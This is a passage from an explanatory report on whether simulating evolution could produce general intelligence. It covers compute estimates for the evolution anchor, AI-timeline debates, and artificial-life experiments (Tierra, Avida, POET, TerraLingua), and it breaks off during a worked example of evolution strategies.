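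A separate estimate based on energy also gives no reason to revise 10^41 downwards. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and a billion years of Earth's energy at that rate would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The result depends heavily on the value assumed for the brain's processing power, for which Ahuja and Schmidt cite published estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

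A simulation might need even more computation than Erdil's 10^45, which is an upper bound only on how much computing organisms could have done. Simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself. For example, a program that tracks the air around a falling leaf has to do a great deal of arithmetic.

Two further criticisms could raise the total. Erdil allows up to six orders of magnitude for the selection effect, in case intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Jennifer Lin argues that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do, since brains have more complicated wiring and can change their structure during life. She suggests estimating the size of that space and the computation needed to search it, but nobody has managed to estimate either.

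### Who pays for the world

Sempere illustrates his objection with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go. Training it meant computing the position on the board as well as the network's response to it. Similarly, simulating an animal means computing what it sees, touches and eats as well as its neurons. He mentions that the recommended hardware for Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and that simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might take more computing power than current supercomputers have.

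In the table of corrections, the environment adds a negligible 4 × 10^29 FLOP to the brains' 10^41, assuming that one computer can simulate the world for all 10^21 creatures. If every worm needed its own computer running Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains.

A middle course is to use as much computation for the environment as for the brains, which would only double the total. The environment would then get 10^25 FLOP/s for a surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, enough to give every plot five metres on a side a computer that meets Minecraft's recommended specifications. This would be ample for a landscape in which large animals walk about and feed, but not for soil in which each plot holds some 50 million worms pushing through individually modelled grains.

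The dispute is about how much of nature's detail helped to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the simplest adequate world and gave up. They could not decide how fine-grained it should be, how much space it needed or which species it could leave out. Microbes, for example, are too small for any animal to see, but they have affected human evolution considerably. Sempere quotes the forecaster Misha Yagudin as saying that an extra 10% would be within the estimate's precision, while a factor of ten would be a mistake and a factor of 10^10 a disaster.

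Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. AI programs already learn in abstract settings such as mathematics and simple games, which take almost no computation to run, and a designer could build a world that rewards reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also consider avoiding the computation needed to simulate a world by giving the creatures robot bodies in the real one. Robots that survive and reproduce in the wild would be difficult to build, and because they would live at normal speed, important developments might take millions of years.

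I think these replies answer the demand for molecular realism, but they weaken the case for treating 10^41 as a safe upper bound. That case relies on evolution having succeeded with that much neural computation in Earth's environment, and it has not been shown that evolution would also succeed in a simpler one.

### Today's computers and the limits of growth

Actual training runs use far less computation than the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. On Cotra's figures, the world's nervous systems do that much computation in two seconds. Epoch later estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, which is 50 seconds' worth. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than the Grok 4 estimate.

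Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports from Epoch's data that the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold each year. At that rate, developers would reach the amount needed to re-run evolution in about 26 years, or in about 20 at fivefold growth. Including better algorithms, effective computation is growing 10.7-fold each year, which would shorten the wait to 14 years. But those algorithmic gains come from training neural networks more efficiently, mostly by gradient descent, and there is no reason to assume that evolutionary search improves at the same pace.

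The growth in hardware also cannot continue for decades, because much of it comes from spending more money. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million. If the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run cost $100 million, which is probably an underestimate, a run of 10^41 FLOP would still cost $2 × 10^16 after that entire fall, or nearly two centuries of the world's present economic output. Her model capped spending on a training run at 1% of the output of the largest national economy.

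Energy is a further obstacle. According to Nvidia's specifications, its H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on up to 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules, without counting cooling or idle time. Erdil's figure for Earth's energy is 4 × 10^24 joules a year, so the run would need about 18,000 years of sunlight for the whole planet. Natural evolution was slower but had a billion years of sunlight. With Shulman and Bostrom's simple single-neuron model, the run would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP and need about 54 million years of sunlight.

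Physics does not rule out the smaller run, of 10^41 FLOP. At room temperature, with 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP, Landauer's minimum for that run is between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 joules, which Earth receives from the Sun in three days to four weeks. Chips would have to become hundreds of thousands to millions of times more efficient to reach that minimum.

### What an engineer could leave out

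These totals assume that a programmer would repeat the whole evolutionary process, including its waste. Shulman and Bostrom think this assumption is far too pessimistic, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence.

Much of the selection in natural evolution was for traits other than intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for instance, evolve against each other, and each improvement on one side removes the advantage of the last improvement on the other. Brains use energy and often delay maturity, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring than a duller one. Learning also has little benefit in a deadly environment, because few animals live long enough to use what they learn. An engineer could remove the parasites from a simulation, give creatures brains that use no energy and don't delay maturity, and let them live long enough for learning to matter.

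Natural evolution is also a wasteful search. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and the process doesn't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A program could record which changes fail and stop trying them. Where a natural population would get stuck on a local peak, a programmer could notice and change the balance between refining good designs and trying new ones, or supply a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

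Cotra's report adds that natural populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than a search needs. Survival is also a noisy test, since a clever worm may be eaten by chance. A designed test can measure the relevant ability directly, and it might take a small fraction of the computation that a brain performs over a natural lifetime.

Some apparent savings are already included in the estimates. Computers run on electricity, so a simulation doesn't need to re-evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy, a task that may have made up much of evolution's work. But an estimate that counts only neurons already excludes that work, so deducting it would count the saving twice.

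Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they have no good basis for choosing. This is a real gap in the argument, since the choice decides whether the project is possible:

| Starting total (FLOP) | After saving 5 orders | After saving 10 | After saving 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 (Cotra) | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| 3 × 10^44 (simple neurons) | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^19 |
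| 4 × 10^51 (detailed neurons) | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^26 |

The top right figure is hard to believe. The K computer could perform 10^16 FLOP in one second, so if that were enough, researchers would probably have evolved a general intelligence by accident. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude is easier to believe if the starting estimate is near the top of the range, but switching from the most detailed neuron model to the most abstract would account for only about ten. The other 15 would have to come from the search itself, for example from smaller populations and tests that require less computation. Reducing Cotra's total by ten orders of magnitude would still leave a run 20,000 times larger than the estimate for Grok 4.

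The savings in computation are hard to estimate because they interact. Halving the population halves the computation per generation but may double the number of generations. A less noisy fitness test makes selection more accurate, but the whole run is wasted if the test measures the wrong thing. Working out how much each change saves would require knowing the shape of the fitness landscape for intelligence, and small experiments can only measure the savings on small problems.

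### Whether such totals predict anything

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the entire method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec's 1988 forecasts. Moravec estimated from the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would match this around 2010 and concluded that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but strong AI did not follow.

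Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people understand about cognition, and how much computing power an AI requires at a given level of understanding. Only the first follows a smooth trend, and he writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third. People who knew exactly what they were doing might build a mind with less computation than a brain uses, while people who knew very little might fail with any amount. Evolution had no understanding, so on this view the computation it used is little help in estimating how much researchers with some understanding would need.

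He also gives reasons to think that brains are a poor guide to how much computation intelligence needs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He also estimates that the brain's computation is roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. These arguments show that a more efficient mind is possible, but not that anyone will soon know how to design one.

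Recent training runs offer some evidence for his main point. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that if the evolution anchor were a literal guide, a system trained with GPT-4's computation should be about as capable as whatever nematodes could evolve in a second or two. But GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs. Its developers had a better training method and an enormous store of human writing, and the evolution anchor accounts for neither.

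Cotra had anticipated part of this objection in her 2020 report. She claimed that some amount of computation between that of a human lifetime and that of all evolution would probably be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, given a few years of work and as much data as necessary. She did not claim that developers would repeat evolution or need 10^41 FLOP. Because a better method would produce the model sooner, she treats the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt also record a reply from Shulman and another commenter, who argued that new algorithms have mostly followed increases in computing power. If so, hardware trends are better evidence about the date than Yudkowsky allows.

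The defence is reasonable, but a bound that covers 13 orders of magnitude, from 10^28 to 10^41, does little by itself to narrow the forecast. The forecast depends almost entirely on the weights that Cotra placed on points in between, and those weights are judgments. Marius Hobbhahn, another forecaster, would cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because he considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient.

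Cotra's original report gave a probability of about 47% that transformative AI would arrive before 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised this to 60%, with 35% by 2036 and 15% by 2030. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a better chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and unexpectedly fast progress, but nothing about how much computing animals have done.

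Alexander thinks that the report's largest error was elsewhere. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, whereas Epoch's later estimate for leading AI systems is about 200%. He gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting earlier dates than Cotra's, but notes that as of 2026 the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared, and that progress had come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed. (His article gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure rather than Cotra's.)

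The question of when AI will arrive is now largely separate from the question of how much computation it would take to evolve it. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against simulated evolution itself, because the proposal is to use the same process whose computation the total describes. Anyone who plans to produce intelligence without understanding it has to expect to need roughly as much computation as evolution used, minus any reductions they can demonstrate.

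### Creatures that might suffer

A successful run would also raise a moral problem. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) raised the question of thinking machines' moral status in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Bostrom applied the concern to simulated evolution in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned that natural selection involves suffering that no ethics board would approve in an experiment, and that a faithful simulation might reproduce it. In Cotra's estimate, 10^21 creatures are alive at any moment, nearly all of them comparable to worms, and nobody knows whether a simulated worm could feel anything. The possibility of suffering becomes harder to dismiss as a run approaches its goal, because the later populations would consist of creatures almost as intelligent as people, and selection would discard most of them. Smaller populations and tests without injury or hunger would reduce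 both the possible harm and the computation needed, but programmers still wouldn't know when to stop a run unless they knew which creatures could suffer.

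## Artificial-life experiments: what has evolved in simulated worlds

No experiment has used anything close to the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor. Artificial-life researchers mostly work with a few hundred or a few thousand creatures at a time, in worlds small enough to run repeatedly with one condition changed.

### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 machine instructions. Ray started with one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that could already reproduce. The program finds its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Then the copy starts running too.

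Programs in Tierra take turns on the processor, with no assigned task and no score. Once about 375 of them have filled 80% of the memory, Tierra starts removing programs, roughly oldest first, although those that make many errors are removed sooner. About one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits elsewhere in memory flip less often.

Ray also needed a machine language whose programs could survive mutation, because in ordinary machine languages almost any random change breaks the program. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address.

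Tierra's pattern matching made parasites possible. One flipped bit in the ancestor's copying routine turns the pattern that marks the routine into the pattern that marks the program's end. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without the copying routine. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code, so these offspring can reproduce by using a neighbour's routine. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour to run on Ray's laptop.

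Programs then evolved other ways of exploiting their neighbours. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions overcame that resistance. When a parasite ran the code of a hyper-parasite, the hyper-parasite captured its processor time and used it to copy itself. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to their own kind then took over, until cheaters of 27 instructions began to intercept the exchanges between them.

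Parasites also preserved variety. Ray ran programs of 20 sizes together with mutation turned off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

Ray programmed none of these relationships, and they remain good evidence that a world without a score can produce surprising behaviour. But each is a way for a program to get copied or to avoid spending resources on copying others, because the soup contained nothing else for a program to be good at.

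Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, about two days on the larger computers he used. In these runs Tierra favoured neither short nor long programs. For the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions of a run, programs stayed about 80 instructions long. They then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800, and Ray saw no lasting move beyond that range. Two populations died out soon after their most common programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that programs this long could no longer copy themselves accurately. At the fixed mutation rate he used, a program of 1,000 instructions has 0.4 to 1 copying errors per offspring, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor.

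Even the growth in length overstates what evolved. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* measured the complexity of organisms in another size-neutral run and reports that they got longer but no more complex.

### Evolving a body along with its controller

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked for the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, evolved simulated animals to perform tasks. The animals were made of rectangular blocks and lived in a world with gravity and friction or, for swimmers, water resistance. Each animal's genetic description was a network of nodes, and each node set the size of a block, the joint that attached it and a small circuit of artificial neurons. An animal could use the same node several times, so a single mutation could lengthen four flippers at once. Sims evolved bodies and controllers together, whereas earlier researchers had evolved controllers for fixed bodies.

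A typical population had 300 creatures. The program tested each one for perhaps ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth and filled the other places with their offspring. A hundred generations took about three hours on 32 processors and included at most 30,000 trials, or three and a half days of simulated time.

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims lists the tasks as swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for control of a green cube. Some swimmers paddled with pairs of flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, creatures crawled, hopped, or rocked themselves forward by waving a limb. Some creatures selected to follow a light could do so from any direction, while others could do so only from certain directions. When Sims moved a water snake onto land, its descendants evolved to crawl.

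Each run tended to settle on one design, so most of the variety came from starting new runs. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, Sims (1994) replaced the fixed fitness measure with contests between creatures. Because success also depends on the opponent, the challenge keeps changing, although the contest itself stays the same.

Selection works well on speed because a creature that moves slightly faster scores slightly higher. These experiments show that evolution can produce a body and its controller together when the score rewards small improvements. They provide much less evidence about abilities that have no obvious partial form.

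### Avida and the EQU function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested more directly whether a hard ability needs simpler ones to evolve first in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, where a self-copying program can gain extra processor time by reading two 32-bit strings and writing the correct result of a logic function. All 32 bits must be right, so a program gets no extra time for a nearly correct answer.

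The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, short for "equals". Its output has a 1 wherever the two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 when both bits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations. Here is one way to do it, with inputs of four bits instead of 32, A = 1100 and B = 1010:

| Step | Calculation | Result | Function | Reward |
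|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 0111 | NAND | × 2 |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N (B or not A) | × 4 |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N (A or not B) | none if already rewarded |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR (A and B differ) | × 16 |
| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU (A and B agree) | × 32 |

A real program also has to read the inputs, move intermediate results around and write the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

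The rewards for different functions multiply, so a program that performs all nine gets processor time about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. Repeating a function earns no extra reward.

Every population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 were blanks, which gave mutation room to work. The ancestor could perform no logic function, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one. Each copy had 0.225 mutations on average, and a run lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's speed. The researchers changed only which functions earned a reward:

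| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested about 21.5 million different programs each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Their failure therefore wasn't due to fewer attempts. No successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the experiment doesn't prove that EQU can never evolve without rewards for simpler functions. But if those rewards made no difference, a gap as large as 23 successes to 0 would arise by chance less than once in 200 million experiments.

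The middle row covers 36 sets of rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved under every set, so no particular simpler function, or pair of functions, was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% may be chance. EQU's evolution depended on having enough other functions to build on. The parents of the first EQU programs already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven.

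### How the populations reached EQU

Lenski and colleagues recorded every ancestor of the successful programs. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with a blank instruction and found that EQU depended on 35 of them, 22 of which also served simpler functions. All but one of the newly evolved instructions that EQU needed were in place before it first appeared. A single mutation could complete the function because selection had already preserved most of its parts for other uses.

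The mutation just before that one disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version of the code. Yet when the researchers reversed the change in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability. They found that EQU similarly depended on a harmful preceding mutation in two of the other 22 successful populations. A search that rejected every loss of fitness would have closed off these routes, though perhaps not others.

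The routes to EQU varied widely, taking between 51 and 721 steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have turned the ancestor into an EQU program. Any given route was extremely improbable, but success was likely because there were so many possible solutions.

Chatterjee and colleagues showed mathematically that a search can cross a flat stretch of the fitness landscape if some process keeps returning it to a point near the target. In Avida, rewards for simpler functions do something similar by keeping the population supplied with programs only a mutation or two away from EQU. When one mutant fails, its relatives can still produce others.

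One objection is that the experimenters rigged the result by choosing a function with useful parts. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such parts, and that EQU never evolved when they removed the rewards for them. That is a good answer for biology, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to evolve intelligence, because logic functions can be ranked by the number of nand operations they need, and nobody has a comparable list of steps towards general problem solving. The list in Avida also ends at EQU. A program that performs EQU can still gain by copying itself faster or performing any functions it lacks, but this environment never rewards anything harder.

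### Measuring open-ended evolution

Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended. But a run that is still producing new forms when it ends might have leveled off if it had continued for another day, so researchers looked for statistics that could reveal a trend.

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) bases its classification on evolutionary activity. The observer first chooses which components to follow, such as genes, whole genotypes or species. Each component has a counter that rises while the component survives. Useless genes can also survive for a while by luck, so the observer usually runs a shadow population with selection turned off and discounts any persistence that luck alone could explain.

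Bedau and colleagues measured how many kinds of component an evolving system contains, how quickly new kinds prove adaptive, and how much activity the average component has accumulated. They used these three statistics to sort systems into those with no adaptive activity, those with bounded adaptive activity, and those where it grows without limit.

Fossils of the past few hundred million years show unbounded activity. According to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Bedau and colleagues argued that no known artificial system showed it. Maley responded with a series of toy models, the last of which passed the test for unbounded activity. The models were so unimpressive that Maley concluded the test must be missing something. A richer simulated world called Geb later passed both the original test and a stricter version.

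Activity statistics measure whether new components persist, but a component can persist without being complicated. A later set of measures, called MODES, therefore tracks change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately. Another proposed sign of open-endedness is that a world produces more novelty whenever it is given more memory and processor time. This test would show whether a stalled world needs a bigger computer or a different design.

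### Why simulated worlds level off

One common explanation is that the worlds are too simple. In Tierra, processor time arrives at a steady rate and every part of memory is alike. *Creativity in Evolution* describes the innovations in such systems as fairly restricted, and attributes this to theorists concentrating on how individuals reproduce and neglecting how to build their environment. Ray expected other organisms to make up for a simple environment, since each new one gives the rest something to adapt to. Parasites and hosts did adapt to each other, but their contests never required a program to understand anything outside Tierra's memory.

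Small population size is another possible cause. A population of a few hundred programs loses variants by chance that a larger one would keep, and it has few places where an odd design can survive long enough to improve. But size alone can't explain the extinctions in Tierra, where the fixed mutation rate made long programs hard to copy. A larger soup with the same mutation rate would have had the same problem, and a programmer could have fixed it by lowering the rate.

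The worlds may also be too fixed. Barricelli's simulations lasted longer when he applied different rules in different regions. Ashford and colleagues add that systems like Tierra and Avida generally lack a way for separate organisms to merge into a new kind of individual, as the ancestors of complex cells did. Ray showed that such partnerships are possible in Tierra by splitting his ancestral program into two pieces that could reproduce only together. He did not know whether any had evolved on their own.

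Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, suggest a deeper difference. The parts of a living body adjust to each other. When experimenters give a tadpole eyes on its tail, the eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain, yet the animal can use them to learn visual tasks without any further evolution. Mutations in such a body have a better chance of being useful because the other parts can compensate, whereas the instructions in an Avida program don't adjust to each other. The paper is a perspective rather than an experiment, so how much this matters for simulations is an open question.

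### Searching for novelty and inventing the problems

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which has no goal and scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes where a robot that heads straight for the exit gets stuck in a dead end. Each robot was scored by the distance between its final position and those of others. In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when the score was closeness to the exit. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, cites the maze experiments as evidence for search without objectives.

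However, a maze has a limited number of end positions, so a search that keeps visiting new ones will soon reach the exit, whereas programs can differ from each other in endless useless ways. The researchers also had to choose final position as the behaviour to compare, which gave the search a large hint.

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the problems as well as the solutions. It starts with a two-legged walker on an easy course and creates new courses by altering old ones, such as by adding stumps or widening gaps. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. POET improves the network by trying random changes to its parameters and moving towards those that score better. It also occasionally tests whether a walker from one course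 does better on another course than the current walker there.

These transfers let POET solve courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. A walker might learn a better posture on one type of terrain and then use it on another, much as Avida's programs reused parts of simpler functions. But *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that POET still optimises success at a task its designers chose, and its walkers only ever learn to walk. An improved version in 2020, with a richer way of describing terrain, kept generating and solving new courses at a steady pace, while the original slowed down. This suggests that the original was limited by its supply of possible courses.

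Clune extended the idea to general intelligence in 2019 with what he called AI-generating algorithms. He observed that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, and proposed automating the design of networks, learning algorithms and training environments together. POET is a small example of automating the design of environments. Clune took human evolution as proof that such a process can work, but his proposal does not require copying evolution and allows gradient descent wherever that is faster.

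Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its output keeps surprising that observer but is more predictable to someone who has studied more of its earlier output. Random noise doesn't qualify, because studying it never makes it more predictable. They reason that a superhuman intelligence would have to make discoveries that are new to people but that people could still learn from, so it would meet the definition.

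This makes open-endedness a property of the finished system and doesn't specify how to build one. Hughes and colleagues expected progress from combining open-ended methods with foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge amounts of human data. Their argument therefore gives little support to evolving intelligence from scratch.

### Worlds that start with trained models

In late 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and its collaborators automated the search for interesting artificial worlds. They used a model trained on captioned images to evaluate pictures of simulations, and searched for worlds that matched a description, kept changing, or differed from each other. The search found new rules for cellular automata and flocking particles, among other things. The model was trained on pictures and text made by people, so what counted as interesting came partly from them.

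Digital Red Queen, from Sakana AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2026, uses Core War, a 1980s game in which short programs try to crash each other in shared memory. A language model writes and modifies the programs, and each round has to produce one that beats its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs got better against human-written opponents they had not been tested on before. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, so the competition improved general skill at Core War without continually increasing variety.

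In TerraLingua, language models control agents that live on a grid, where they look for food, exchange energy, send messages, reproduce and die. The agents can also leave texts that later agents read and revise. A separate language model analysed the records without intervening, and identified cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and branching families of texts.

These results are hard to interpret as the evolution of intelligence. *TerraLingua* explains that the parameters of the models in such systems usually stay fixed, so any growing complexity has to come from the shared environment. The culture therefore changes without any change in the agents' underlying ability. The agents had also learned from human writing, which is full of norms and governments, so it is difficult to tell how much they invented and how much they remembered.

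| System | What it starts with | What a trained model does |
|---|---|---|
| BFF soup | Random bytes | Nothing |
| Tierra and Avida | A hand-written program that copies itself | Nothing |
| Sims's creatures | Random bodies and controllers | Nothing |
| POET | An untrained walker and an easy course | Nothing |
| Sakana AI's search for worlds | Simulation rules with adjustable settings | Judges the results |
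| Digital Red Queen | The game Core War | Writes and alters the programs |
| TerraLingua | Language-model agents on a grid | Controls every agent |

Only the first four rows show what evolution can do without using human text or images, though people still designed the machine language, the physics or the task. Zare proposes returning to this approach with a world of simple units that compete for energy and learn without human goals, but the proposal is theoretical. Zare also concedes that the energy rule, which decides what survives, is itself designed.

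### Whether a bigger run would be enough

The most capable organisms that evolved from scratch in these experiments are far from general problem solvers. An Avida program computes up to nine logic functions, and POET's walkers cross difficult terrain similar to what they practised on. No organism in these experiments learned to solve a type of problem that its ancestors had never faced.

The runs were also extremely small. A population in the EQU experiment executed about 10^10 instructions. Even if each instruction took a thousand operations on a real computer, the total would be only 10^13 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute used to train Grok 4 could support a run 50 trillion times larger, which would still be far below the evolution anchor. So the failure of small worlds to produce intelligence is weak evidence about what a very large one would do.

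There is better evidence that more computation would not help these particular designs. In Avida, the populations that got no reward for simpler functions tested nearly twice as many programs and still never evolved EQU. An organism that already performs all nine rewarded functions gains nothing from a tenth, however long the experiment runs. Progress in the original version of POET slowed until its designers gave it a richer set of courses. In each case, the limit was set by what the simulated world rewarded or could contain, and people moved it by changing the design.

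Even a better-designed world may need far more computation to produce anything close to intelligence, and nobody knows how much. Researchers could investigate this by taking a world that has not yet stalled, increasing its size by factors of ten, and checking whether its organisms' abilities keep growing. There is little reason to expect such growth from enlarging Tierra or the EQU experiment without changing their design.

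## Experiments comparing evolution with random search and gradient descent

A simulated world that produces an intelligent creature does not show that selection was needed, because random search with the same number of tries might have done as well. Gradient descent might also have produced such a creature with far less computation. Researchers have made both comparisons, mostly on tasks much narrower than general intelligence, and in one of the earliest the learning method performed poorly.

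### A learning machine that lost to chance

Around the time of Barricelli's experiments, Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student who had spent a summer at IBM, tried to have a computer improve short programs. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* describes how he simulated a very simple computer named Herman on an IBM 704 and connected it to a "teacher" and a "learner". The computer scientist Marvin Minsky explains the procedure in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A random generator produced a program of 64 instructions for a task such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. After each run, success or failure changed the standing of individual instructions, so an instruction that had often appeared in a given place in successful programs became more likely to appear there again.

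The experiment that Friedberg reported in 1958, in the first part of *A Learning Machine*, was not quite an evolutionary algorithm, because it graded parts of programs instead of copying whole ones. It relied on the same hope that partial successes would add up, but they did not. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. The paper describes this as "limited success". *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports several hundred thousand errors before the first successful trial, and estimates that a task made up of two tasks this hard would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million computer hours.

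Even a learner with no information about the problem should do as well as random search, so a result worse than chance needs explaining. Minsky's explanation starts from what he called the mesa phenomenon: a small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its performance or a very large one. The landscape of performance therefore consists mainly of flat regions. A search that changes one instruction at a time stays in one region and keeps testing programs that fail in the same way. Random search picks each program independently, so it tests a different region each time.

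Minsky thought the deeper problem was credit assignment, or deciding which of the many parts of a success deserve credit for it. An instruction in a working program may be essential, useless, or useful only in combination with others, so rewarding instructions individually preserves many useless ones.

*A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), the second part of the study, compared improved machines with versions that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky objected that even with the improvements, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the system was still a little worse than chance. He suspected that the improvements worked only by making the search more random. The two claims are compatible, because a machine with scoring can beat the same machine without it while both do worse than independent guessing.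 The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal in this literature.

Breaking a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty did work, without any reinforcement. Minsky concluded that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of methods that solved the last. The only alternatives he could see were advanced resources supplied at the start, or "fantastic exploratory processes" of the kind found perhaps only in organic evolution. Four decades later, the Avida experiments gave good support to his claim that a graded sequence is needed, with 23 successes when simpler functions were rewarded and none when they were not.

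### Perturb, score, average

Minsky also described a search that suits numbers better than instructions. Every parameter of a machine jitters at random around its current value, a detector correlates each jitter with changes in the machine's output, and the result slowly moves the value. Modern evolution strategies work in much the same way. They apply to anything that a list of parameters can describe, such as a neural network, and one round has four steps:

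1. Make N copies of the current parameters θ, and add a different random perturbation to each. The perturbation is σε, where ε is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the change.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score, f(θ + σε).
3. Multiply each perturbation by the score of its copy, and average the results.
4. Move θ a small distance in the direction of that average, then start again.

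As a formula,

θ_new = θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ f(θ + σε_i) ε_i,

where the sum runs over the N copies and α sets the size of the step. No copy survives the round. The population affects the next generation only through the average, unlike the strings on Goldberg's roulette wheel.

A case with two parameters shows why this works. Suppose the score is twice the first parameter minus the second, both start at 1, and σ is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, the perturbations here are plus or minus one instead of draws from a bell curve:

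| Perturbation | Parameters tried | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.1 |
| (+1, −1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 1.3 |
| (−1, +1) | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.7 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 |

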